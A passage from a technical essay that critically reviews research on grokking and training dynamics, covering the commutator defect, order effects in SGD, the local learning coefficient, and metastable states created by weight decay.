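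In the main paper's learning-rate sweep, the largest defects reached about 10,000 at low learning rates but only 20 to 60 at high ones. Xu suggests that slow training gives curvature more time to build up. Small steps also let the weights settle closer to the bottom of a valley, where gradients are smaller, and keep training stable at higher curvature. The defect alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

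### Cross-entropy weakens the objection

The parabolas exaggerate the problem in one respect. Their curvature stays constant as the gradient vanishes, whereas Xu's networks train with cross-entropy, whose curvature also falls as the network becomes confident.

The logistic loss shows what difference this makes. Let batch A contain one example with input 1 and batch B one with input 2, and let the network's score be the weight times the input. If p_A and p_B are the probabilities the network assigns to the right answers, the gradients have lengths 1 − p_A and 2(1 − p_B), and the curvatures are p_A(1 − p_A) and 4p_B(1 − p_B). The factors 1 − p cancel, leaving

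D = |2p_B − p_A|

When the weight is 0, both probabilities are 0.5 and the defect is 0.5. When the weight is 7, both are above 0.999 and the defect is 1. Between these two weights, the gradients shrink at least 500-fold and the curvatures at least 270-fold. The defect doubles even though curvature falls sharply, so this is another case where the defect doesn't follow curvature. It also shows that shrinking gradients don't always make the defect grow dramatically.

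The defect's growth depends on whether the gradient shrinks faster than the curvature. For a single confident example, the two shrink together. In a batch of 512, the gradients of different examples can also cancel, because some push a weight up and others push it down, while their curvatures mostly add. The gradient can then shrink faster than the curvature, as it does in the valley. Memorisation therefore does not automatically produce the growth that Xu reports for the operations that grokked, which was 500 to 2,000 times the early value. That growth could come from cancelling gradients, rising curvature, or both.

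Weight decay may also contribute to the rise in the defect. Halving normalised weights quadruples the curvature but only doubles the gradient, so the defect doubles. Over the average delay in Xu's runs, decay alone would shrink these weights to 9% of their size and raise the defect elevenfold, just enough to pass the relative threshold. This can't be the whole explanation, because Xu saw the defect accelerate to a comparable degree in models that trained on the same operations without weight decay and never generalised.

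### Rounding errors

The distance between the end points is tiny, so rounding error is a practical problem. Single-precision numbers, the usual format for training, carry about seven significant digits. Near 0.1, neighbouring numbers are about 7 × 10⁻⁹ apart, and each probe step rounds every weight to one of them. For a network with 290,000 weights of roughly that size and two steps in each order, rounding alone would separate the end points by about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

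With η = 0.001, the product of the step lengths is 10⁻⁶ × G², where G is the gradient length. Rounding would then contribute about 2 to the defect when G is 1, and over 200 when G is 0.1. When G is below about 0.002, the updates to most weights would be less than half the gap between neighbouring representable numbers, so those weights would not change and the defect would fall towards zero.

These are rough figures, and whether rounding affected Xu's plots depends on how the code stores the weights and how small the gradients became. The follow-up applies "adaptive scaling" when gradients are too small for single precision, which should reduce any rounding error. Precision is a known problem in these tasks. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* reports that, without regularisation, training pushes networks into floating-point errors in the softmax, the function that turns output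 scores into probabilities. After the network overfits, the gradient mostly scales up the scores without changing any answers.

Sweeney avoids subtracting two nearly equal sets of weights by computing H_B g_A and H_A g_B directly as Hessian-vector products. Each product takes about as much computation as two gradients, so the total, including g_A and g_B themselves, is about six gradients instead of four. When Sweeney approximated the products by finite differences, predictions based on them became 4 to 12 percentage points less accurate.

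### The control that would settle it

Plotting the distance between the end points before any division, the length of the gradients, and a separate estimate of the Hessian's largest eigenvalue against training time would show what drives the defect. Every measurement of the defect already computes the first two. If the gradients shrink while the distance and the eigenvalue stay level, the defect's rise is a by-product of fitting the training data. If the distance grows while the gradients keep their length, order-dependence has really increased, and the eigenvalue would show whether curvature increased with it. Plotting the cosine between the gradients would cover the remaining factor.

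No published study appears to have put these curves side by side. In the closest one, *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained transformers on modular addition and multiplication at once and measured both the defect and the Hessian's lowest eigenvalue. A negative eigenvalue means that the loss curves downwards in some direction, so the weights are not at a minimum.

| Weight decay | Lowest eigenvalue reached (mean) | Cosine between same-task gradients | Defect at the last checkpoint |
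|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −63 | 0.77 to 0.84 | 82 to 144 |
| 0.5 | −36 | 0.47 to 0.76 | 837 to 1,288 |
| 0.1 | −17 | 0.14 to 0.49 | about 0 |
| 0 | −50 | 0.04 to 0.42 | 0 to 52 |

The commutator defect doesn't track the lowest eigenvalue. The defect is about ten times larger at a weight decay of 0.5 than at 1.0, although the lowest eigenvalue is less extreme at 0.5. Xu attributes this to the runs at 0.5 ending in the middle of the transition. The comparison is rough in any case, because the eigenvalue and the defect may come from different points in training, and the lowest eigenvalue gives little information about the largest.

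Under the simplest version of the shrinking-gradient objection, networks trained with little or no weight decay should end with very short gradients and therefore very large defects. The defects in the bottom two rows are instead small or close to zero. Xu attributes the value at 0.1 to full convergence after grokking, but convergence shrinks the numerator and denominator together, and in the logistic example the defect settled at 1, not 0. Steps too short to register in single precision would give a defect of zero, and gradient lengths would show whether that happened.

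### Inside and outside the learned subspace

The defect is a single number, but the difference between the end points, δ = θ_AB − θ_BA, also has a direction. Xu compares this direction with the learned subspace, the few directions that account for most of a run's movement. To find them, Xu saves the attention matrices every 100 steps and uses principal component analysis to find the two directions in which each matrix moved most. Two layers with four matrices each give 16 directions, but the comparison with chance uses 24.

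Any δ splits into a part inside this subspace and a part perpendicular to it. Xu divides the length of the perpendicular part by the length of δ and gets about 1.000 in all 36 conditions (six operations, with and without weight decay, three seeds each). Xu concludes that the curvature lies outside the directions the network uses to learn, and does not push training out of them.

A value near 1.000 is almost guaranteed, however, when the subspace has 24 dimensions and the whole space has 290,000. The part of a random vector that lies inside the subspace has about √(24/290,000) = 0.009 of the vector's length, so by Pythagoras the part outside has √(1 − 0.009²) = 0.99996 of it. Even if the inside part were three times as long as expected by chance, the outside share would still round to 1.000. Xu acknowledges that the high dimension explains the value near 1, and therefore compares the learned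 subspace with random subspaces of the same size.

The part of δ inside the subspace was 1.8 to 2.9 times as long for the learned subspace as for the random ones, so δ is more aligned with the learned directions than chance would give. The paper's abstract nevertheless cites the ratio as evidence that δ is orthogonal to the subspace "even relative to random baselines". The follow-up paper correctly describes a ratio above 1 as alignment. The ratio also makes it unlikely that δ consists only of rounding errors, which have no obvious reason to favour the learned directions.

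Part of the excess may arise because Xu's learned directions lie entirely within the attention matrices, which hold about 131,000 of the 290,000 weights, whereas the random subspaces extend over all the weights. If δ lay wholly in the attention matrices but pointed in a random direction there, the ratio would be √(290,000/131,000), or about 1.5. Random subspaces drawn from the same matrices would be a fairer control. Some real alignment would probably remain under that control, since location can contribute a factor of at most 1.5.

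If the weights start inside the subspace and steps on either batch keep them there, both end points lie inside it, and so does the difference between them, δ. A δ that points out of the subspace therefore shows that at least some of the probe steps leave it, which is the opposite of what Xu infers. A better baseline wouldn't fix this problem. In a space of 290,000 dimensions, however, one would expect almost any gradient steps to leave the subspace.

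Xu also compared δ with the direction in which training moved. The average cosine was about what random vectors would give, 0.0015, which shows no relationship. The paper describes the network's path as actively avoiding high curvature, but avoidance would require alignment below the chance level. Alignment was 0.18 to 0.86 times that level at a learning rate of 0.0001, and 1.4 to 1.8 times at 0.01.

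How much of δ lies inside the subspace depends heavily on how the subspace is chosen. Later in the same paper, Xu replaces the directions of past movement with the leading singular vectors of the weight matrices. Nearly all of δ then lies inside, a share 50 to 200 times that of a random subspace. The share falls to between 0.3 and 0.5 during memorisation and recovers to over 0.9 after grokking. A second test with singular vectors is hard to reconcile with the first, because it finds alignment above chance during memorisation and below chance afterwards. The claim that curvature is confined to directions outside the learned ones therefore holds, at best, for one definition of "learned".

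Xu's multi-task experiments again give an outside share of 1.000, with two or three tasks and at every non-zero weight decay tested. These replications add little, given the dimensions. Changes in the ratio are more informative. In the marked-numbers task, Xu found that the ratio fell from a median of 9.7 in the first fifth of training to 2.1 in the last fifth, so the order effects lost most of their alignment with the learned directions as the network converged. Xu separately tested whether grokking needs movement outside the subspace by blocking parts of the gradient.

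### Order-dependence in other research

Researchers used the Lie bracket to study training well before Xu applied it to grokking. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, traces the subject back to Recht and Ré, who in 2012 described order effects through products of matrices that don't commute. Smith and colleagues derived the Hessian-gradient term for shuffled mini-batches in 2021. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (2023) averages over all orders of a fixed set of batches and finds that the remaining deviation acts like a penalty added to the loss. *Randomised Splitting Methods and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) uses Lie brackets to analyse the errors that build up over mini-batch steps. *How iteration order influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (2025) uses the bracket as a correction to approximate taking the steps in reverse order, which made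 training more stable.

Sweeney uses the commutator bracket to decide which of two datasets a model should train on first. The bracket's component along the gradient of a target task predicts which order gives the lower loss on that task. For a language model with about a billion weights, the prediction was right in 93% of 1,020 trials after one step on each dataset, and in 81.5% after 20 steps on each. *Commutator Memory* (2026) applies the same bracket to reading and steering language models.

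This is good evidence that the bracket contains information about training. It supports the numerator of Xu's measure more than the measure as a whole, because Sweeney estimates the size of an order effect from the bracket itself, and that estimate shrinks as the gradients shrink. Xu divides by both step lengths, which can make the defect grow even while the order effect shrinks.

LeDoux treats the order of training examples as a cause of learning, and tested this on modular addition with a modulus of 9,973 and 0.3% of the possible pairs for training. Networks that saw the examples in the same order on every pass reached 99.5% test accuracy within 487 passes for one fixed order and 659 for another. When the same data was reshuffled as usual, test accuracy was 0.30% after 5,000 passes. LeDoux argues that the Hessian-gradient terms add up when the order is consistent and largely cancel when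 it is random. The standard grokking experiment uses shuffled data, so even a large defect there doesn't mean that batch order had much influence on the outcome.

Xu's probe also takes plain gradient steps, while the grokking runs it accompanies use AdamW. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, shows that AdamW's running averages of past gradients create a different and usually larger order effect. In a window of 16 steps with a typical setting, the first gradient has a weight of 0.815 in the final position and the last has a weight of 0.100, so swapping two batches matters even where the landscape has no curvature. Halving the learning rate quarters the order effect of plain gradient steps but only halves that of AdamW. The prediction method that was right 81.5% of the time after 20 plain steps on each dataset was right only 57.1%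 of the time with AdamW, where guessing would give 50%. The defect can still describe the loss landscape at the weights AdamW has reached, but it doesn't measure how strongly the AdamW run depends on the order of its data.

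## When second-order curvature is not enough

In the two-weight network, every point on the curve ab = 1 fits the data perfectly. A large network has many ways to change its weights without changing its fit, so its best weights form surfaces. The loss is constant along such a surface, and the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue for each independent direction along it. These minima are called degenerate.

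The Hessian can't distinguish flat directions from ones in which the loss rises as the fourth power of the distance. Its trace and largest eigenvalue leave out even more information, because they depend mostly on the most sharply curved directions. If a thousand gently curved directions became completely flat during training, both numbers might barely change. The local learning coefficient is an attempt to measure what these measures leave out.

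### Measuring volume instead of curvature

Take a minimum, draw a small ball around it, and measure the volume V of the weights in the ball whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the minimum. Tightening the tolerance shrinks the volume. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

Here λ is the local learning coefficient (not an eigenvalue), c is a constant, and m is a whole number that is 1 in the simplest cases, where the logarithm drops out. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) defined the coefficient in *The Local Learning Coefficient* by adapting a quantity that Sumio Watanabe had defined for whole models.

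With a single weight w and a loss of w², the loss is within ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of width 2ε^(1/2). With a loss of w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4). The coefficients are the exponents of ε, 1/2 and 1/4.

| Loss | Second derivative at 0 | Width at ε = 0.01 | Width at ε = 0.0001 | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
| 100w² | 200 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 1/2 |
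| w⁴ | 0 | 0.63 | 0.2 | 1/4 |
| Constant (w between −1 and 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The Hessian at w = 0 is zero both for a loss of w⁴ and for a loss that doesn't depend on w, but the local learning coefficient differs between the two. The coefficient stays the same if a valley is made a hundred times steeper, so a low coefficient does not imply low sharpness.

When each weight adds its own term to the loss, the terms' coefficients add. An ordinary statistical model with d weights, each adding a quadratic term, has a coefficient λ of d/2, so 2λ works as an effective count of weights. This addition rule can fail when weights multiply each other. For example, the losses w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴ both have a zero Hessian at the origin, but their coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4.

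Rescaling the weights also leaves the coefficient unchanged. In the two-weight network, the nearly perfect weights form a strip along the curve ab = 1. The strip is about seven times narrower at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), but its width is proportional to √ε at both points. The coefficient is therefore 1/2 at both, whereas the largest eigenvalue differs. Lau and colleagues prove that any smooth, reversible change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged, because the change affects only the constant c. Dinh and colleagues' objection to sharpness therefore doesn't apply to the exact coefficient.

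### Why a low coefficient might favour the general rule

The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, Watanabe's account of Bayesian learning in models with degenerate minima. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all possible weights. After n examples, the probability of a region depends on its free energy, approximately

F ≈ n · L + λ · log n

where L is the training loss at the region's minimum. Lower free energy means higher probability. If two regions fit the training data equally well, their probabilities are roughly proportional to n^(−λ). With 1,000 examples, lowering the coefficient by 1 makes a region about 1,000 times more probable.

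Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) apply this to grokking in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They argue that the memorised and general solutions both have almost no training loss, but the general one has a lower coefficient. They note that this concerns which solution is preferable, not when training moves from one to the other. The theory describes a Bayesian learner that receives more and more data, whereas a grokking network keeps training on the same data.

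A model with a low coefficient also hasn't necessarily learned a simple rule. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight w whose output is w⁸ times a simple function plus (1 − w⁸) times a random lookup table. The coefficient is 1/2 where the model computes the simple function and only 1/16 where it reproduces the table. They consider the example contrived, but it shows that the link between low coefficients and general rules has to be established by experiment.

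### How the estimator works

Nobody can compute the volume directly in hundreds of thousands of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the coefficient from a random walk near the current weights w*:

1. Record the training loss at w*.
2. Take a small step that combines a push down the gradient of a mini-batch, a pull back towards w*, and random noise.
3. Repeat for hundreds or thousands of steps, discard the early ones, and average the loss over the rest.
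4. Subtract the loss at w*, and multiply the difference by nβ.

In symbols, with step size s and a pull of strength γ,

w ← w − (s/2) · [nβ · ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise of variance s

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss − L(w*))

Here n is the number of training examples and β is an inverse temperature, set to 1/log n by default. A lower β lets the walk reach points of higher loss.

Without the pull, the method gives the right answer for both one-weight examples. In a valley with loss ½cw², the walk settles into a spread with an average excess loss of 1/(2nβ). This average doesn't depend on c, because the walk spreads less in a steeper valley. Multiplying it by nβ gives 1/2. For a loss of w⁴, the average excess is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4.

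The pull brings curvature back in. With it, a quadratic direction of curvature c contributes

½ · nβc / (nβc + γ)

This is close to 1/2 when c is far above γ/(nβ) and close to zero when c is far below it. The estimate is therefore a soft count of the directions whose curvature exceeds a threshold, so rescaling a network can change it even though the exact coefficient stays the same. Cullen and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 5, which puts the threshold at about 0.17.

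The step size is the hardest setting to get right. The walk becomes unstable and the estimate diverges if the step is too large, while a step that is too small doesn't let the walk spread out in time, making the estimate too low. With the step size of 0.0001 that Cullen and colleagues used, the spread in a direction at the threshold takes roughly 1,000 steps to settle, while their walks consist of 100 discarded steps and 600 samples. They treat the absolute values as uncertain and compare only estimates made with the same settings.

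Another weakness is that the definition requires a minimum, and a network in training is usually not at one. On a slope the walk drifts downhill, and the average loss can fall below the starting loss, which makes the estimate negative. On a uniform slope with a gradient of length G, the estimate from a fully settled walk is −(nβG)²/γ. With nβ = 30 and γ = 5, that is −1.8 for G = 0.1 and −180 for G = 1. A stronger pull reduces the drift but also makes the estimate less sensitive to the shape of the loss. Weight decay adds to the problem, since it holds the weights slightly away from any minimum of the training loss.

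Cross-entropy creates a further difficulty in grokking. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its output scores always lowers the loss, so no finite setting of the weights is a minimum. Like the Hessian measures, the estimate can then fall simply because the network becomes more confident.

### Checking the estimator

Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, the most realistic networks for which the exact coefficient is known. These networks only multiply their input by a series of matrices. In more than 500 randomly generated networks, with between about a thousand and 100 million weights, the estimates followed the true values closely. They also did so when the walk started from trained weights. Each range of sizes needed separately tuned sampler settings.

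In ResNet18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with five seeds per setting, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower coefficients and better test accuracy, even where the training loss had reached zero. The true coefficients for these networks are unknown, so the estimates can't be checked against them. Learning rate and batch size also affect ordinary sharpness, so the experiment doesn't show that the coefficient provides any information beyond sharpness.

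A simpler test went less well. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, fitted polynomials, for which the coefficient should be about half the degree. The estimates came out too low, and lower still when the inputs covered a narrower range. Lakkapragada suggests that different polynomials become the same function on a limited range, but two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval. The pull towards w* is a likelier cause. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, x¹⁰ never exceeds 0.001, so the weight on that term hardly affects the loss and falls far below the threshold. (The highest degrees tested also had more weights than the 500 data points could determine.)

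### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed study of the coefficient during training, in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They trained a language model with about 3 million weights on ordinary text, and a transformer with about 50,000 weights on a regression task. The regression task was to predict the next output in a series of inputs and outputs produced by a hidden linear rule. They divided each run into stages at the points where the coefficient levelled off, and then looked for changes in the network's behaviour.

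| Model | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from the current token alone |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Learns common short sequences and starts using position |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads begin to focus on the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and look at what followed |
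| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learns the best guess that ignores the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Improves on typical inputs, gets worse on unusually large ones |

Each run also had a final stage that showed no significant change. The stages were similar across five seeds of each model, though three of the language runs had extra divisions late in training.

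The coefficient changed at roughly the same time as these abilities, not clearly before or after them. The match wasn't exact; for instance, the regression model's context-free guessing was at its best slightly after the first boundary. The attention heads that later formed the induction mechanism did begin to work together early, in the second stage, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs showed it. However, this was found by comparing weight matrices, not from the coefficient. The stage boundaries also couldn't serve as warnings in their present form, because smoothing the curve and locating the points where its slope is zero requires data from later in the run.

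The direction of the change is also hard to interpret, and a falling coefficient is not a reliable sign of better generalisation. In the regression model, the coefficient was still rising late in the stage when the network learned to use the examples. It then fell sharply while performance on unusual inputs worsened. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that part of the fall came from weights collapsing in the normalisation layers, which left the output insensitive to many other weights.

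For the regression model, they also compared the coefficient with the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues. The Hessian measures revealed only one of the four stage boundaries. From about step 20,000, the curvature fell while the coefficient kept rising, and from about step 120,000 the curvature rose again. This is good evidence that the two measures can move in opposite directions in a transformer. But because they used the coefficient to define the boundaries, the comparison isn't evidence that the coefficient is the better guide to ability.

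The study is observational, despite the word "drives" in its title, and Hoogland and colleagues leave the question of cause to future work. The title of the version published in 2025 replaces "drives" with "and".

### Modular addition

Cullen and colleagues measured the coefficient during grokking. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, each of which squares its input, on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 53. They used squared error, which avoids the problem with confidence. Across 100 seeds, training accuracy was near its maximum almost immediately, while validation accuracy stayed low for a long time. The average coefficient peaked before the network generalised, fell as validation accuracy climbed, and was still falling after accuracy had levelled off. They cite a similar result that Panickssery and Vaintrob reported in 2023.

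The peak is a possible early warning, but curves averaged over 100 seeds don't show how much notice it would give in a single run. A plot of only successful runs also can't reveal false alarms.

More surprisingly, the Hessian trace tracked the transition as well as the coefficient did. It closely followed the coefficient, peaking before the transition and falling during it. The two diverged only after the network had generalised, when the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues interpret this as weight decay simplifying the network while sharpening the directions it still uses. The close agreement before that point may partly reflect the pull in the sampler, which makes the coefficient estimate sensitive to ordinary curvature.

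The fall is better regarded as an experimental finding than as a confirmed prediction, because their formulas don't straightforwardly predict it. For addition modulo p with K hidden units, the memorising solution has a coefficient of at most ½pK, and the general solution has ½K(3p − 1). With p = 53 and K = 1,024, these come to 27,136 and 80,896, so the general solution's coefficient is higher. The comparison isn't like for like, since the first formula treats the hidden layer as frozen and counts only the output weights. Cullen and colleagues also note that a solution with fewer distinct units would have a lower coefficient, but by their formula it would need fewer than 344 of the 1,024 to get below the memorising maximum.

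Lakkapragada asked whether the coefficient could explain how long grokking takes. The idea, borrowed from chemistry, is that the logarithm of the delay depends linearly on the change in free energy between the memorising and the general solution. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Among these, the relationship had the predicted slope but explained little of the variation in the delay. The calculation needs the coefficient from after generalisation, so it couldn't have predicted the delay in advance. In chemistry, the rate depends on the height of the barrier between two states, which Lakkapragada had no way to estimate. A second test, on 60 very small networks that go through several transitions, was inconclusive because the sign of the slope depended on how the transitions were detected.

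### Delayed generalisation in a large language model

Pretraining a large language model uses most of the text only once, so the model can't memorise a small dataset and then train on it for thousands more passes. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for something comparable to grokking in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights. They studied ten checkpoints, evenly spaced over pretraining, across mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry.

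Li and colleagues counted a training text as memorised from the checkpoint where its loss became low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on standard benchmarks. Benchmark scores began to improve steadily only after the model had memorised a good deal of text, and mathematics and code required more memorisation than the other subjects. Grokking happened at different times for different groups of texts. When the researchers paired groups of training texts with similar test questions, the delay between memorisation and generalisation varied from pair to pair and was longer for texts memorised later.

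This is weaker evidence of grokking than the arithmetic experiments provide. Li and colleagues grouped the test questions by the checkpoint at which the model began to answer them correctly and consistently. Accuracy within each group has to rise around that checkpoint, so the grouping partly explains why the jump is sharp. "Memorised" also has a looser meaning here, because the loss on a text can become low before the model has trained on it. The general lag between low loss and better benchmark scores doesn't depend on the grouping, but the two measure performance on different tasks, and one task could simply be harder.

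Li and colleagues tracked OLMoE's internal changes through its routing. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. After the loss on a group of texts levelled off, the routes for texts on the same subject became more similar. The average difference between routes correlated with benchmark accuracy at −0.93 to −0.98, while the training loss had no consistent relationship with accuracy. These correlations don't show that routing changed before accuracy did. They come from fewer than ten checkpoints, chosen from the period when accuracy was already rising, and any two quantities that change steadily over the same period will correlate strongly.

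None of these measures describes the curvature of the loss. The paper's theory uses a matrix called H, but this records how similarly the model treats pairs of inputs and is not the Hessian. The study therefore does not establish whether sharpness or the local learning coefficient changed during the delay. Researchers could check using OLMoE's public checkpoints. Hoogland and colleagues report that the computation needed to estimate the coefficient grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Their less computationally demanding estimates for a whole training run of the 3-million-weight model took about two hours on Google's TPU chips, which would scale to around 4,700 hours for OLMoE.

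## What a metastable state is, and a model that has one

Curvature and the local learning coefficient describe the loss close to one setting of the weights. They don't show whether the surrounding region is enclosed, which matters if training gets stuck there and has to escape.

A metastable state is a local minimum separated by a barrier from a lower minimum. *Kramers' law* (Berglund, 2011) defines the barrier using the highest loss on each path from the metastable minimum to the lower one. The barrier's height is the smallest of these values minus the loss at the metastable minimum. The path with the lowest maximum usually crosses the barrier at a saddle, where the slope is zero and the loss falls along one line but rises in every other direction.

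A network that follows the gradient in very small steps lowers its loss with every step, so it can't cross a barrier without random noise. Other features of the loss landscape can also delay training, but they don't trap it. The examples in this table use a learning rate of 0.01.

| Where the network is | Example | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Metastable minimum | Every way out leads uphill | Stays forever |
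| Close to a saddle | Downward curvature of 1, starting a millionth of a unit from the saddle | Moves one unit away in about 1,400 steps |
| Flat valley with slow drift | Slope of 0.001 along the floor | Moves one unit in 100,000 steps |
| Sharp ravine | Walls with a curvature of 100, slope of 1 along the floor | Moves one unit in 100 steps |

A direct test for a trap is to remove the noise by computing each gradient on the full training set and taking small steps. If the network still generalises, it didn't need noise to cross a barrier.

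### How long an escape takes

The theory of noisy escape comes from chemistry and physics. For a barrier ΔL and a temperature T that is low by comparison, the average escape time τ follows the Arrhenius law:

ln τ ≈ ln C + ΔL / T

Plotting ln τ against 1/T gives a straight line whose slope is the barrier. Raising the barrier from 5 to 10 times the temperature makes the average escape take about 150 times as long.

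Kramers and Eyring worked out the constant C, which depends on curvature. In one dimension, it is 2π divided by the square root of the product of the curvature at the minimum and the absolute value of the curvature at the top of the barrier. Quadrupling the curvature at the minimum therefore halves the escape time. For a given barrier height, a sharp minimum is easier to leave than a flat one, which is a difficulty for the idea that networks get stuck because a region is sharp. Berglund notes that in many dimensions, a broad pass over the barrier also shortens the escape time.

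The law also predicts how much escape times vary. When the noise is weak, they follow an exponential distribution, so a network that has been stuck for a long time is no closer to escaping. About 5% of runs should take more than three times the average, and another 5% should escape within a twentieth of the average. Among the five transformers that Manir and Rupa trained with different seeds, the longest delay was about 2.5 times the shortest. If the delays came from one exponential distribution, a spread this narrow would have only about a 2% chance of occurring. With only five runs, this is weak evidence against a single barrier. Several barriers in a row would give a narrower spread.

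### Mini-batch noise as a temperature

The noise in mini-batch training can act like a temperature. The gradient on a random batch of B examples differs from the full gradient by an error whose variance is roughly proportional to 1/B. Each step multiplies that error by the learning rate η, so it adds variance proportional to η²/B. If training time is measured as steps times learning rate, one unit of time takes 1/η steps, and the variance accumulated over it is proportional to η/B. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) identifies this ratio as setting the scale of the noise. Doubling the batch size or halving the learning rate should then halve the effective temperature.

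The approximation holds only for some settings. *On the different regimes of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) finds that η/B governs training when batches are small enough for noise to dominate, but not above a critical batch size that depends on the amount of training data. Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, show that the scaling also fails at large learning rates or very small batches. According to *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026), escape can follow different laws if the noise has heavy tails, meaning that very large kicks are fairly common.

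Thermal noise is equally strong in every direction and at every point, but the strength of mini-batch noise varies with both. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, found that mini-batch noise near a minimum is roughly proportional to the Hessian, so it is strongest along sharp directions. In their formula, the logarithm of the escape time still grows in proportion to B/η, but curvature now affects the exponent as well as the constant, so networks leave sharp minima exponentially faster than flat ones. They varied sharpness, batch size and learning rate separately on a standard test function, and each time the results matched the formula with a correlation above 0.99.

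For squared error, Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, derive a noise strength that is also proportional to the current loss. The escape time then depends on the ratio of the loss at the saddle to the loss at the minimum, raised to a power that grows with B/η. With a power of 10, climbing from a loss of 0.01 to 0.02 takes about 900 times as long as climbing from 1.00 to 1.01, although the two barriers are equally high. They report that noise seems to shrink with the loss for cross-entropy too. If so, a network that has memorised its training data would have very little noise to help it escape.

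### How weight decay creates a trap

Ziyin and Ueda (2022) showed in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* that weight decay creates metastable states in linear networks with at least two hidden layers. Weight decay here is a penalty on the squared weights (L2 regularisation), included in the loss.

Three weights in a row are enough to show the effect. The network multiplies its input by all three, and the best value for their product is f. If all three equal u, the loss is, up to a constant,

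½(u³ − f)² + (3β/2)u²

where β is the strength of weight decay. Near u = 0, the penalty grows as u² while the improvement in fit grows only as u³. The loss therefore rises at first, however useful the feature is, and zero is a local minimum. A lower minimum can exist further out, where the better fit outweighs the penalty. With only two weights, both terms grow as u² and there is no trap.

*Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) works this out for whole matrices of weights. Without weight decay, a deep linear network has many saddles but only one minimum, counting equivalent settings of the weights as one. Weight decay turns some of the saddles into local minima. As β rises, each learned state passes two thresholds. At the first, its loss equals that of the state without the feature, and at the second, it stops being a minimum and disappears. Physicists call this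 a first-order phase transition. Between the thresholds, the learned state is still a minimum but no longer the lowest one, so the state a network ends up in depends on where it started, which is known as hysteresis.

### The Ersoy–Wiesner experiments

Ersoy and Wiesner propose that grokking is hysteresis of this kind. They trained linear networks with three weight matrices, two inputs, two outputs and hidden layers of width 10. They report 170 weights in total, although these layer sizes give 140. The 512 training examples contain two features, each a correlation between a direction in the input and a direction in the output, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8.

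Once the layers are balanced, the loss separates into one term per feature, each of the same form as in the three-weight example. The network can therefore be in one of three states, having learned neither feature, only the stronger one, or both. To create a trap, the experiment first trains the network with a weight decay β too strong for one or both features to survive, and then lowers β to 0.32. An epoch is one pass through the data, which here takes eight steps.

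| Starting point | β | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.32 | Learned both features in about 10 epochs |
| Only the stronger feature | 0.32 | Learned the second after about 5,500 epochs |
| Neither feature | 0.32 | Learned the first after more than 7,000 epochs and the second after more than 10,000 in total |
| Only the stronger feature, 25 training examples | 0.0025 | Learned the second after about 1,500 epochs |

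The delays are long and end abruptly, as in grokking. However, Ersoy and Wiesner deliberately placed the networks in the traps, and the networks that started from random weights avoided them. Ordinary grokking runs start from random weights, so the theory also needs to explain how training gets into the trap.

The first three experiments had no large gap between training and test error, but the fourth was designed to produce one. With only 25 examples, the training data represented the weaker feature poorly, and test error stayed well above training error until the network learned that feature. The network still couldn't memorise its data, because a linear map with two inputs can't reproduce noisy outputs exactly. Training error was far above its final level during the plateau, and fell together with test error. In the networks that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan studied, by contrast, training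 loss stayed almost level during the transition. Ersoy and Wiesner argue that memorisation isn't essential to grokking, and that a network with many features could appear to memorise when it has learned only some of them.

The fourth experiment is also doubtful as a case of noise-driven escape. The stated batch size is 64, but there were only 25 examples, so if each batch contained all of them, there was no mini-batch noise. The barrier would also have been only about 0.00000001 for a feature strength of 0.8. The Arrhenius law assumes that the network settles into the trap, but 1,500 epochs of one step each would be too short for that, because weight decay would need at least 2,000 steps to shrink a weight to about a third of its size. The network could plausibly have drifted slowly away from a nearly flat point instead.

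### Recomputing the barrier

The published equations disagree about the size of the barrier. Let s be the strength with which the network has learned a feature, which is u³ in the three-weight example. Ersoy and Wiesner give the loss for one feature in a three-layer network as

½(s − f)² + (β/2)s^(2/3)

but the condition they give for its stationary points is

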